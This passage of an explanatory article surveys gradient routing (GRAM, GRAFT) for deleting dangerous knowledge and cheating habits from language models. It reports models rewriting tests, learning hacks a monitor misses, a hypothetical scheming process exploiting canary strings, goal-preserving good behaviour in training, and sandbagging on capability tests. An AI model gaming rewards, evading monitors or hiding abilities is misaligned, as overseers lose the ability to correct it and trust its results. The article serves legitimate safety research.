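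Whether the modules are on while the model makes its attempts probably matters more. A pass-or-fail score carries very little information, so reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts the model has never seen. If the developer has deleted the virology module, the model will rarely answer a hard virology question correctly, and training has little to reinforce. If the module is on, the model answers correctly more often, and ordinary training makes those answers more likely by updating the core as well as the module. In effect, the core then trains on virology text that the module helped produce. Even with the module deleted, a model with search tools could find virology papers and be rewarded for summarizing them.

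These are inferences from how reinforcement learning works. To test them, a developer could train a GRAM model and a filtered model on the same tasks, with the modules on in one run and off in another, and compare their virology scores after ablation.

### Diamonds and ghosts

Routing during reinforcement learning dates back to a 2024 paper by Cloud and colleagues, who trained a 273,000-parameter network to move around a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. Each episode ended when the agent reached either one or after 32 steps. The researchers wanted the agent to go to the diamond and not the ghost, but the training code could identify which one it had reached only if that square was under oversight. Each of the two squares was under oversight with a fixed probability, and the agent could observe whether it was.

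This last detail makes the problem hard for ordinary training. Cloud and colleagues tried a reward of −1 for reaching an observed ghost and 1 for reaching anything else. The agent learned to avoid observed ghosts and to walk to unobserved ones whenever they were closer than the diamond. No reward function can fix this, because a reward can depend only on what the training code observes.

For routing, they gave the network two small expert networks, $E_D$ for diamonds and $E_G$ for ghosts, and a gate $\Gamma$ between 0 and 1 that mixed their outputs:

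$$\Gamma\,E_D + (1-\Gamma)\,E_G.$$

The reward was 1 for reaching either square. After an observed episode, the update went only to the expert for the square the agent had reached, and the gate learned to select that expert. After an unobserved episode, everything updated as usual. At the end, setting $\Gamma$ to 1 switched off the ghost expert.

The resulting agent performed fairly well even when only 1% of squares were under oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight. It almost never went only to a ghost, but it still walked onto one that lay on its shortest path to the diamond. Because of this, a version of filtering with access to every outcome eventually beat it, though at 10% oversight that version needed three to four times as many training steps to catch up.

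In one control run, Cloud and colleagues kept the routing on but fixed the gate at 0.5, so that both experts always contributed equally. Early in training the experts specialized somewhat, but on average the specialization faded as training continued. This is discouraging evidence about whether a separation can survive reinforcement learning, since the routing was still active. However, the run trained a tiny network from scratch, and a pretrained language model with well-developed modules may behave very differently.

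### Reward hacking and the trouble with penalties

The agent that went to unobserved ghosts is a simple case of reward hacking, which also affects frontier models. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as cheating, in which a model scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests that are supposed to check its program. Developers' safety reports show that recent frontier models cheat in this way, and some research suggests that the behavior can spread to deception and sabotage of research.

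A monitor, such as a keyword detector or another language model, can check each attempt and deduct points for cheating, but every monitor misses something. A small task in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* makes the consequences easy to calculate. The model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and a flawed reward adds 0.1 if the answer contains the word "actually" or "indeed". The monitor deducts 10 points when it detects "actually", but it doesn't detect "indeed".

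| Answer | Reward without a penalty | Reward with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The two padded answers score equally well without the penalty, but the penalty makes the one padded with "indeed" score best, which trains the model towards the hack that the monitor can't detect. Discarding flagged attempts rather than penalizing them has a similar effect, because the only high-scoring attempts left to learn from are undetected hacks.

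### GRAFT step by step

Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), which Hu, Ward and their colleagues published in October 2026, uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update. Both padded answers keep their 1.1 points, so training does not favor the undetected one. The method allows the model to learn to cheat, as long as it does so in weights that the developer will delete.

The developer starts with a trained model, freezes all its weights and adds two small MLPs to each block. They run in parallel with the block's own MLP, so the block computes

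$$\operatorname{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x),$$

where $g_R$ is the retain adapter and $g_F$ the forget adapter. The forget adapter is the removable part, and the frozen model and the retain adapter together make up the core. Both adapters output zero at first, so the model begins training unchanged. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, each adapter has 64 hidden units per layer and 28.3 million weights in total, about 0.35% as many as the base model.

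At each training step, the model makes a group of attempts at every prompt with both adapters on. The reward function scores the attempts and the monitor flags the ones that it recognizes as hacks. GRAFT builds on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same prompt. An attempt's advantage says how strongly training should encourage or discourage it. In GRAFT, the advantage of an attempt with reward $r$ is

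$$\hat{a} = \frac{r - \operatorname{mean}(\text{rewards of the unflagged attempts})}{\operatorname{sd}(\text{rewards of all the attempts}) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the mean over all the attempts instead.

Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks and one honest success, each with a reward of 1, and one honest failure with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.75, so before division by the standard deviation, the honest success has an advantage of 0.25 and the failure has −0.75. Only these two attempts update the retain adapter, so the negative advantage it is trained on would be three times as large as the positive one. The researchers found that this imbalance made the model unstable once the forget adapter was off. Subtracting the mean of only the unflagged attempts, 0.5, gives the two attempts balanced advantages of 0.5 and −0.5.

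The monitor's flags then determine the updates.

| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| Flagged | Both | None | Double |
| Anchor | Retain only | Normal | None |

The doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter doesn't get. Without the doubling, the model would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty. The Adam optimizer would normally cancel much of the doubling, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. The researchers therefore had Adam calculate that size as if no routing had taken place.

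Anchor updates train the model with the forget adapter off, which is the form users will get. Ideally, they use a separate set of similar tasks where the model has no way to cheat. Like the batches that GRAM's core processes alone, these updates are meant to prevent co-adaptation. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Roland and colleagues found that low-rank adapters worked about as well as small MLPs in GRAM but gave weaker localization in GRAFT. They explain this with an extreme case in which each adapter can add any matrix to the same weight matrix $W$, so the layer uses $W + \Delta_R + \Delta_F$. Only the sum affects the loss, so an unflagged attempt gives $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_F$ exactly the same gradient, and they tend to learn the same things. Parallel MLPs have their own hidden units and can develop differently. Identical gradients may have been less of a problem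 in GRAM because its modules were switched off for most of the data.

### An arithmetic task with an editable test

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the model a few numbers to combine into a target, using each number once. For example, it could reach 98 from 44, 19 and 35 by adding them. The prompt also contained a short test program, and the model returned both its solution and the test. It received the full reward if the returned solution passed the returned test.

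The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the check that it had used each number once, or swapping in easier numbers. The monitor caught every case of the first hack and none of the others. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on data that included some cheating, so that it would reliably discover the hacks. After this fine-tuning, it cheated on 4.7% of attempts.

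Without intervention, the model went on to write trivial tests most of the time, and training collapsed in two of three runs. A reward penalty eliminated the trivial tests, but the model learned to delete the number check on about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. When the researchers simulated that developer choosing among the runs without GRAFT, using only the reward and the detected hacks, the chosen model cheated on 28% of attempts.

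With GRAFT, the full model wrote trivial tests on up to 38% of attempts. After ablation, it cheated in any way on 1.6% of attempts, averaged over eight runs, which is less than before training. The researchers also measured honest problem-solving in a version of the task where cheating was impossible. The paper says GRAFT improved on the starting model by about 16 percentage points on this measure, but its results table shows 79.2% against 60.2%, a difference of 19 points.

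Deleting an adapter isn't enough by itself. When the researchers updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model solved the problems equally well but still cheated about 22% of the time. The anchor tasks, which were LeetCode programming problems, don't explain the result either. Training on them alone improved the arithmetic only slightly, and GRAFT worked just as well without them, with 0.4% cheating and a 77.8% solve rate.

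Inoculation prompting, a competing method, came close to GRAFT's performance. The developer instructs the model to cheat during training and removes the instruction afterwards, so that the model associates cheating with the instruction. In the main experiment, this reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both cheating and problem-solving. It also needs no adapters and no monitor during training.

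The forget adapter had also learned more than a single hack. On programming problems with a similar format, the model with both adapters cheated on 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model and 9.9% after ablation. The model with both adapters mostly cheated by writing the visible tests' answers into its program, which the arithmetic task didn't allow. But the rate varied a lot between runs, and the effect depended on the prompt format. In four of five versions with less similar prompts, cheating stayed within about two points of the starting model's rate, and ablation made the model three to seven points worse at the tasks.

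### Six small environments

The researchers also trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, on six very simple tasks. In each task, a flaw in the reward let the model score higher through some form of cheating on half of the prompts, and the researchers deliberately designed the monitor to miss some of this cheating.

| Task | Hack that earns extra reward | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
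| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Repeats with other words in between |
| Add two three-digit numbers | Inserting "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers without "indeed" |
| Sort a list of numbers | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text added |
| Answer questions about objects | The same four words | Answers with only "indeed" |
| Say which country a city is in | The same four words | Answers without "indeed" |
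| Answer a boss or a curious student | Flattering words such as "lovely" | Answers without "beautiful" |

Penalties and filtering nearly eliminated detectable hacks, but the models learned undetectable ones instead. Before ablation, the GRAFT models used both kinds of hack and never learned to prefer those the monitor missed. After ablation, they cheated less than models trained with any other method and did the intended tasks better than the untrained model.

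However, the monitor still affected the reward for some attempts in these runs. The researchers had trouble finding separate anchor tasks for such a small model, so for a fifth of all attempts they used the same tasks with the forget adapter off and a 2-point penalty for flagged hacks. This gave the retain adapter some incentive to evade the monitor, though a much weaker one than if every attempt had carried a penalty.

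GRAFT worked well with a monitor that missed hacks at random, often reducing cheating considerably even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the hacks it could recognize. It was more fragile when the monitor's blind spot changed. When the researchers swapped which words the monitor could and couldn't detect on the addition task, the ablated model cheated about 60% of the time. Before training, the model had used the detectable kind of padding about four times as often as the undetectable kind, so after the swap the monitor probably missed most of the model's existing cheating. A classifier's blind spots pose the same danger in pretraining.

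### Supervised training on coding agents' work

The largest test used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models working on multi-turn programming tasks. Half of the records contained reward hacking. A random 20% of these were labelled and updated only the forget adapter. The remaining hacks made up about 44% of the unlabelled records. Nearly all the unlabelled records updated both adapters, and a random 1% of them served as anchors.

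On 99 new tasks, the researchers added a prompt that told the model to find a way around the intended solution. The GRAFT model didn't hack any of them. The untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both hacked about 30%, and a model with the same adapters but no routing hacked about 80%. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks without hacking as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

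GRAFT did better than perfect filtering, which is odd because the filtered model had never trained on a hack. The frozen base could evidently hack when told to, so the retain adapter must have been suppressing an ability the base already had, possibly because more than half of the unlabelled records were honest. The forget adapter made hacks more likely, so the retain adapter had to counteract this to predict those records well, and its suppression of hacks would remain after ablation. That would be co-adaptation that happened to help. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and it notes that ignoring a user's instruction to hack isn't necessarily desirable.

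The result also comes from one training run and one attempt at each task. The model hacked on none of the 99 tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. GRAFT had a clear advantage only when the researchers prompted the model to cheat. Without that prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including the version without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

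### Why undetected hacks can disappear too

The retain adapter gets a normal update from every undetected hack, so it isn't obvious why ablation should remove those hacks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* proposes three mechanisms, including inoculation and absorption, which are also candidate explanations in pretraining.

The third, which the paper calls preempting exploration, is specific to reinforcement learning. Once the model earns the full reward with trivial tests, deleting the number check adds no reward. The undetected hack therefore never becomes common, and the retain adapter has few examples to learn from. This happened with Qwen3-8B, where the undetectable hacks never became common during training.

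If preemption explains that result, the monitor has to catch whichever hack the model finds easiest. It did in the arithmetic experiment, where it caught trivial tests, the hack that ordinary training converged on. A frontier developer can't count on this, since a monitor is most likely to miss the hacks that nobody expected. But preemption can't be the whole explanation. In some of the small tasks, the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training, and ablation still removed them. Preemption also can't explain results from supervised fine-tuning, where the model doesn't explore.

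The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for the other two mechanisms is thin. A developer who doesn't know which mechanism provides the protection can't predict how far it will extend beyond the hacks the monitor detects.

### Where GRAFT falls short

GRAFT often left the model worse at the intended task than a reward penalty did. Unflagged attempts, including honest ones, update both adapters, so some useful skill ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is ablated. A developer who trusts the monitor might reasonably prefer the penalty. Developers can also combine the two methods, for instance by penalizing what one monitor detects and routing what another detects.

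A more serious failure occurs when the model always cheats. In a harder version of the sorting task, the researchers removed an instruction that had identified the prompts where copying the list earned no reward. The model then copied the list every time, so it never produced a correctly sorted one for training to reinforce. GRAFT can't fix this because it doesn't change the reward. A penalty did slightly better, since it made sorting worthwhile on at least some prompts.

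Without anchor updates, performance after ablation fell almost to zero on two of the six small tasks and below the untrained model's on a third. Large coding environments may have no comparable tasks that are certain to be free of hacks. The researchers suggest using easier tasks as anchors, since people can check them more thoroughly. In another set of runs, they used the prompts that didn't allow cheating as anchors, and the ablated models never cheated, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor. But the anchors may have produced much of the improvement on the intended tasks.

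The reinforcement learning experiments were also much simpler than a frontier developer's. The model gave a single response to each prompt, whereas agents may take hundreds of actions before receiving a score. If an agent works honestly for an hour and then edits a test, GRAFT routes the whole attempt to the forget adapter, including the honest work. The monitors were fixed rules with simple blind spots, and the researchers haven't tried routing with a language model as the monitor. They also chose tasks where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't indicate how often penalties fail in practice.

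Extra computation is less of an obstacle, because training on an attempt takes about as much computation as with ordinary adapters of the same size, and most runs needed a similar number of steps. In some of the small tasks, though, the ablated model stopped cheating only after the reward had levelled off, so the developer would have to keep training past that point.

### Using GRAFT on a model routed in pretraining

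GRAFT has only been applied to models that were pretrained normally. If a developer applied it to a GRAM model, the frozen base would protect the pretrained separation in one important way, because no weight in the core or the modules could change. Reinforcement learning therefore couldn't move virology knowledge from the virology module into the original core, and deleting that module would remove the same weights as it would have before reinforcement learning.

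The retain adapter, which the developer would keep, could still learn virology. It is large enough to hold a lot of knowledge, with more than half as many weights in Qwen3-8B as a module that holds a whole subject in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model. If the virology module was on during training and the tasks included virology, rewarded answers would train the retain adapter on the subject. The monitor wouldn't prevent this, because it looks for cheating, not for virology.

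The developer would therefore need to route by subject as well as by behaviour. They could, for example, add a third adapter for virology, send it the updates from every attempt that a classifier labels as virology, and delete the adapter together with the virology module. As in instruction tuning, the developer would also have to choose whether to delete the module before or after this stage.

A method that removes cheating may not remove knowledge of virology. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing needed to do something, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether the model does it. For example, finding the shortest path to a ghost is a capability, while choosing to take it is a disposition. They speculate that dispositions are easier to localize, because wanted and unwanted behaviour often need the same capabilities. GRAFT mostly removes a disposition,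 since the ablated model can presumably still write a test that always passes. Pretraining methods such as GRAM are meant to remove the knowledge itself, which is harder.

Further training after ablation can change dispositions again. So a developer who finishes with supervised fine-tuning, as K2-Horizon's developer did, would have to keep routing updates during that stage or train only on carefully checked examples.

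If the developer instead trains all the weights, both the core and the modules can change, and some of the changes could teach the core virology. To prevent this, the developer would have to mask the core's updates on every attempt that involves a restricted subject, as GRAM can do in pretraining. Nobody appears to have tried this with a model that was routed from the start.

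## Arguments for and against gradient routing as a frontier-safety bet

Before pretraining starts, a developer has to decide whether to route a frontier model, and most of the experiments that would show whether the separation lasts haven't been done yet. Routing is therefore a bet that removing something from the model will limit either misuse or misalignment. Removing virology could limit misuse, because someone who wants help making a pathogen can't get it from a model that doesn't know how to make one. Removing a goal or a habit, such as cheating on tests, could limit misalignment, in which the model itself pursues something the developer didn't intend. Success with virology is weak evidence that routing would work for deception, because a classifier can recognise a virology paper by its topic, but no topic marks the data that teaches a model to deceive.

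### Deletion without the model's cooperation

A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals and classifiers, can't restore weights that the developer has deleted. Cloud and colleagues add that a developer could show that a model lacks an ability by trying to fine-tune the ability back in and failing. Ordinary behavioural tests can't show this, because a model could hide the ability during testing.

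This argument covers only what was in the removable part. The core of a large model can still be fairly good at the removed subject, so the developer needs refusals for whatever remains. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token-level filtering generalized better from refusal training than an unfiltered model did. One might have expected the opposite, since a model that knows little virology could be bad at recognising virology questions and so harder to train to refuse them. An ablated model may not behave the same way as a filtered one, because its core can have trained on some of the restricted text.

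In a 2025 post, Nardo suggests marking dangerous documents with canary strings, unique codes that let developers find a document in their training data. One commenter replied that a scheming process inside the removable modules could use these codes to tell when an update will reach it. During all other training, it could give the rest of the network problems whose solutions would suit the process's own aims. This is conjecture, and such a process would have few opportunities if the modules were off for most general text, as they are in GRAM.

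The worry is more serious in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts instead of text the developer chose. A model that understood the routing could influence which of those attempts a monitor flags. The claim that removal doesn't need the model's cooperation is therefore more convincing for virology knowledge learned in pretraining than for cheating learned in reinforcement learning.

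### Different versions for different users

Developers already give vetted customers access to stronger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues object that this access is set for whole models and accounts, so a customer gets either every capability or a model that is weaker at everything. With modules, a developer could grant access to one subject at a time. An early version of Nardo's post gives the examples of a pharmaceutical researcher with access to chemistry and biology, a security analyst with access to cybersecurity, and a high school teacher with access to basic science minus its dangerous applications. Cloud and colleagues propose a "principle of least capability", under which the developer asks which risky abilities each user needs and ablates the others.

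The argument assumes that the developer can tell which users to trust. That is realistic for a few biosecurity laboratories but much less so for millions of ordinary accounts, and even a vetted laboratory can employ someone dangerous. Modules also let the developer control who can use the knowledge but not what they use it for. The virology that helps to design a vaccine is in the same module as the virology that helps to design a pathogen, so anyone with the module has both. Restricting access still helps, because it cuts the number of people who have the module from everyone to a few hundred.

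The best reply is that adapters on a filtered model provide the same control and performed about as well in the main comparison. Routing has a clear advantage here only when customers need several subjects switched on together.

### Doing more with weak labels

Nardo also argues that filtering assumes a clean division between dangerous and safe text. If the division is imperfect, a capable enough model will learn dangerous facts from the supposedly safe text, because those facts help predict it. Nardo cites the 2024 experiment on forest stories, where routing raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3 when half of the stories were labelled. With a quarter labelled, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15. Some of the difference arose because routing had also made that small model worse in general.

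A LessWrong user named the gears to ascension doubted that the knowledge would stay in the removable weights. The user argued that gradients flowing back through those weights would train earlier layers, which the developer keeps, to hold the same knowledge. The user gave about a 63% chance that the network would still learn the bad behaviour significantly better than with filtering, and suggested blocking gradients from flowing back through the removable weights to earlier layers.

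Later results mostly contradicted this. SGTM closes this path for labelled text by freezing the core's weights on that text, without blocking the gradient. GRAM leaves the path partly open, but even with half of its labels missing, the ablated model was much worse at the restricted subjects than a filtered model. However, those labels were missing at random, and most of a real classifier's errors are not random.

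### Open-weight models without the dangerous part

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's classifiers. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* points out that suppressing knowledge is only plausibly effective when people use a model through an interface the developer monitors. A developer who releases weights therefore has a stronger reason than most to leave the knowledge out.

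With routing, the developer could publish the core and keep the modules on private servers, so one pretraining run would produce both a public and a private version. But a developer who only wants the public version can get it by filtering the training data, which has fewer ways to go wrong.

In another reply to Nardo, Sanderson favoured filtering for this use, because filtered models were known to resist relearning and Sanderson knew of no similar test on a routed model. SGTM and GRAM have since done about as well as filtering in relearning tests, although the tests on protein models suggest that filtering may not delay a determined person for long. Sanderson also expected frontier developers to choose the method that performed better, which was filtering in 2024, but the gap has since narrowed a great deal.

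Sanderson thought the main benefit of routing was feasibility, since labelling part of the data is much easier than filtering all of it well. This is right about the labels but leaves out the training code, which is harder to build for routing.

### When the dangerous and the useful are the same knowledge

The most serious objection to the misuse bet is entanglement. A model may store dangerous and useful knowledge in the same features, so that removing one damages the other.

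Cloud and colleagues encountered this problem with handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code (here 32 numbers) and reconstructs the image from it. They wanted the digits 0 to 4 represented in one half of the code and 5 to 9 in the other. Routing achieved this only with a heavy penalty on the size of the numbers in the code, which pushed the network to use as few of them as possible. Filtering couldn't do it, because an autoencoder trained on only some of the digits learns a code from which the others can be accurately reconstructed. All digits share strokes and curves, much as virology and ordinary medicine share cells and proteins.

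Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, measured how far ordinary language models separate different kinds of knowledge on their own. They used three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each MLP hidden unit, they recorded its average activation $M_d$ on text from each of four domains $d$ and calculated the share belonging to each one:

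$$\sigma_d = \frac{M_d}{\sum_{d'} M_{d'}}$$

A unit with no preference scores 0.25 on all four domains. The researchers scored the units once for English, Spanish, Chinese and code, and once for four groups of academic subjects. They then switched off the 2% of units that most favoured one domain and compared the damage with the damage from switching off the same number of random units.

Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the units had a share above 0.6 for one language or for code, but none of the 939,008 units did for an academic subject. Switching off the Chinese units in the 7-billion-parameter model raised its loss on Chinese by 8.58 more than switching off random units did, and its loss on English by only 0.013 more. Switching off a subject's units lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, and on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points. Yet a simple classifier could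 identify the subject from the model's internal activity more than 85% of the time, so the models distinguished subjects such as biology and physics without keeping them in separate units.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate groups of units form only where the training data was already separate at the level of tokens. Chinese and English use different tokens, while biology and physics papers use mostly the same ones. The comparison is imperfect because they measured languages by loss and subjects by multiple-choice accuracy. Four broad groups could also hide narrower specialists. But GRAM's results follow a similar pattern, with Lisp much easier to remove than cybersecurity.

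None of the three models had been through routing, so the study shows the obstacles routing faces but not whether it overcomes them. Its most useful finding is that switching off the code units cut accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random units did, even though the problems were in English. The exact figures are noisy because the test used only 150 problems, and one model scored about five points higher with random units off than with everything on. Still, a cybersecurity module could likewise hold some general reasoning ability, which would be lost when the module was deleted. GRAM's loss on general text barely changes when a module is deleted, but an average over web pages could easily fail to show damage to a skill like this.

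Entanglement affects filtering as well as routing, so it isn't a reason to prefer filtering. Anthropic calls it a deeper open problem for both data filtering and GRAM. A developer could respond by removing narrower knowledge that few harmless abilities depend on, such as laboratory procedures for enhancing viruses. That would make labelling harder, because such procedures appear in otherwise ordinary papers.

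### Reading the missing knowledge

A model doesn't have to remember virology if it can read about it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can look for that information itself. No developer would remove the ability to read and summarize, because these are general skills.

For this to defeat removal, a suitable document must exist, someone must find it, and the model must be able to apply it. The last is doubtful, because one paper doesn't replace the background knowledge a model gets from thousands, such as which steps usually fail and why. But GRAM's ablation mostly impaired the model on technical terms, and a paper repeats its technical terms often enough for a model to pick up many of them.

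Developers who run their own servers can inspect search results and uploaded files before they reach the model, but they can't inspect knowledge in the weights this way. A classifier could block virology documents for customers without the virology module, so removal and screening would work better together than separately. Screening doesn't help with open-weight models, because their users control the whole system.

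The published tests of SGTM and GRAM don't measure how much an ablated model improves when given relevant documents. A developer could give the same virology papers to an ablated model, a filtered model and an ordinary one, then ask all three to solve problems that the papers don't answer directly. If the ablated model did nearly as well as the ordinary one, deleting the module would have done little more than require users to supply the papers themselves.

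### Working it out again

A model that reasons well enough might reconstruct the knowledge its developer removed. For language models, this is mostly conjecture. The closest evidence is the filtered protein model that improved on viral proteins after training only on non-viral ones, but it did so by generalizing from similar data rather than by reasoning step by step. In theory, Nardo's argument about learning dangerous facts from safe text applies to the core of a routed model as well as to a filtered model.

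A simple calculation shows why the danger could arrive suddenly. Suppose that a procedure depends on ten facts the ablated model lacks, and that it can work out each of them independently with probability $p$. It gets all ten with probability

$$p^{10},$$

which is 11% when $p$ is 0.8, 60% when it is 0.95 and 90% when it is 0.99. A moderate improvement in reasoning could therefore undo most of the protection. Real facts aren't independent, and one stubborn gap might be enough to stop the whole procedure.

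How easily a model can rederive missing knowledge probably depends heavily on the kind of knowledge. A model looking for flaws in software can run the program, see whether an attack works and try again, so it gets many chances at each missing step. A model can't discover how a mutation changes a virus's behaviour without laboratory data. If rederivation becomes a practical problem, it will probably appear in cybersecurity first. It should also take long chains of reasoning, which a developer monitoring the model's reasoning could notice more easily than a fact the model recalls at once.

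### Rival models that keep the knowledge

If a closed model loses its cybersecurity knowledge, attackers can still use the ablated version or the strongest open-weight model, whichever is more capable. The benefit of removal therefore can't exceed the capability gap between closed frontier models and open-weight models.

That gap is fairly short in cybersecurity. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the earlier GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow tasks and seven on longer exercises. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models seem to be catching up.

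A few months can still be valuable. If trusted security teams have the full version while everyone else has the ablated one, the teams can find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These measurements are weak evidence about virology, where the gap could be longer or shorter.

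The objection also applies to refusals and classifiers, because using them on a closed model doesn't affect its rivals. It weakens the case for spending heavily on any of the three methods in cybersecurity and gives more reason to get open-weight developers to remove dangerous knowledge too.

### Removing goals and habits

Some uses of routing against misalignment would still remove knowledge, such as what a model knows about its own tests. A developer can label the training data for this by topic, as with virology. Routing goals and habits would require labels based on behaviour.

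| What the developer removes | Danger it is meant to limit | Source of the labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, cybersecurity | Misuse | Topic of the text | Pretraining experiments with SGTM and GRAM |
| Knowledge of training and testing | Misalignment | Topic of the text | Arguments, no routing experiments yet |
| Cheating and other habits | Misalignment | A monitor of behaviour | The diamond and ghost task, GRAFT |

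Cloud and colleagues hoped from the start that routing would help people oversee a model using only a few labels. They suggest letting bad motivations form in a chosen part of the model and then deleting them. GRAFT removed cheating that its monitors couldn't detect, which is the best support so far.

The hope depends on the model misbehaving where a monitor can sometimes see it. If a model behaves well throughout training in order to keep its goals, the monitor has nothing to flag, so there is nothing to route. This no longer looks far-fetched. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found the model reasoning, unprompted, about how its actions might shape future models. In their examples it seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but they warn that the same reasoning could protect bad ones. GRAFT's success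 with crude cheating is weak evidence about a model that behaves well to keep its goals. Cloud and colleagues also left open which behaviour a developer would localize in a real system.

They also hoped for specialized AI, such as a technical researcher that doesn't know about human society or psychology, or an assistant that can operate computers without knowing how they work. Turner's reason, given in his 2024 talk, was that a model trained to help with machine learning research may also learn to model human psychology, and so how to game the people using it. The idea is attractive, but psychology is a much harder target than virology. Almost everything people write involves what someone wants or believes, so a model could learn psychology from nearly any text, and a model that didn't learn it would probably be bad at understanding requests.

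*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, November 2026) suggests a narrower target: filtering information about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms out of the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. Routing that information into a removable part is another option. The aim is to preserve developers' ability to catch alignment failures in the short term and to make metagaming less useful. Metagaming is reasoning about how the developer will test or grade the model instead of about the task. Cam, who works with the research group Geodesic, is confident that this would be somewhat useful but says the reasons rest heavily on intuition, and wants more experiments before making formal recommendations.

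Routing knowledge about monitoring and tests into a module that can be switched off may be the most promising way to use topic labels against misalignment. Even a model that reasons very well would struggle to work out which monitor a company runs or how a particular test is scored, because these details are arbitrary. The best counterargument is that a model can learn about its training from the training itself. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, which removing documents from pretraining wouldn't prevent. A model that helps with AI safety research would also need the module switched on, so it would lose the protection, and inside an AI company it may be the model whose misalignment would do the most harm.

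Nardo also proposes using such a module for monitoring. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because it recognises the test. The developer could gradually turn down the module that holds the model's knowledge of testing, from full strength to zero, and measure the score at each step. Turning down part of a model normally makes it worse, so a rising score would be a strong sign that the model had been holding back. An unchanged score would not rule this out, since the model might recognise tests in some other way.

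### Whether developers will adopt it

Anthropic has filtered weapons-related information from pretraining data in earlier research, and would benefit commercially from selling restricted versions of a model. Even so, GRAM hasn't been applied to any of its production models, and the company adds that "we're not sure it ever will be".

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues thought the most likely reason for routing to fail was reduced performance, either because the separation is unnatural for a neural network or because routing is a poor way to create it. That now looks too pessimistic for knowledge of a subject, where the measured losses are a few percent. Complexity seems the more likely obstacle, and it would extend into post-training. The teams responsible for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning might also have to maintain labels and masks, and one stage that ignored them could spoil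 the separation. Filtering would require much less work from those teams, although they would still have to keep restricted text out of their data.

Developers accept complexity when the benefit is large enough, but adapters may provide the benefit of gradient routing more simply. An executive with a release date to meet could reasonably reject gradient routing for that reason.

### When routing would be the right choice

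A developer who has a good classifier and needs only one version of a model should filter the pretraining data. If a few customers each need access to one restricted subject, adding adapters to the filtered model is better than gradient routing, because the developer can retrain a bad adapter without repeating pretraining.

Routing becomes the better choice in two situations. The first is when the classifier misses a large share of the restricted text, perhaps a third or a half, and the text it misses resembles the text it catches. A filtered model would then learn much of the subject, and adapters couldn't remove that knowledge. The second is when customers need several restricted subjects at once, in combinations the developer can't predict well enough to train a joint adapter for each. Routing could plausibly also be better when there is too much restricted text for an adapter to learn,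 but there is little evidence for this.

Even then, the developer should first check that removal would be worthwhile. This takes little compute if the developer tests a smaller filtered model, with relevant documents in its prompt and access to search. If that model is already good enough at the dangerous task to worry the developer, removing the same knowledge from a larger model won't make the larger model safe. The developer also needs either a way to continue routing through every later stage, or evidence from a smaller model that the separation survives without it. A trial run with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens would take only about 1% of the full run's pretraining compute, so it is worth doing first.

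A developer can decide separately whether to use gradient routing for habits. GRAFT adds its adapters to an already pretrained model, so a developer can try it on an ordinary model and discard the adapters if it fails. It makes sense when penalties are training the model to evade the monitor, the monitor catches the kinds of cheating that the model finds first, and there are enough trustworthy tasks to keep the model useful after ablation.
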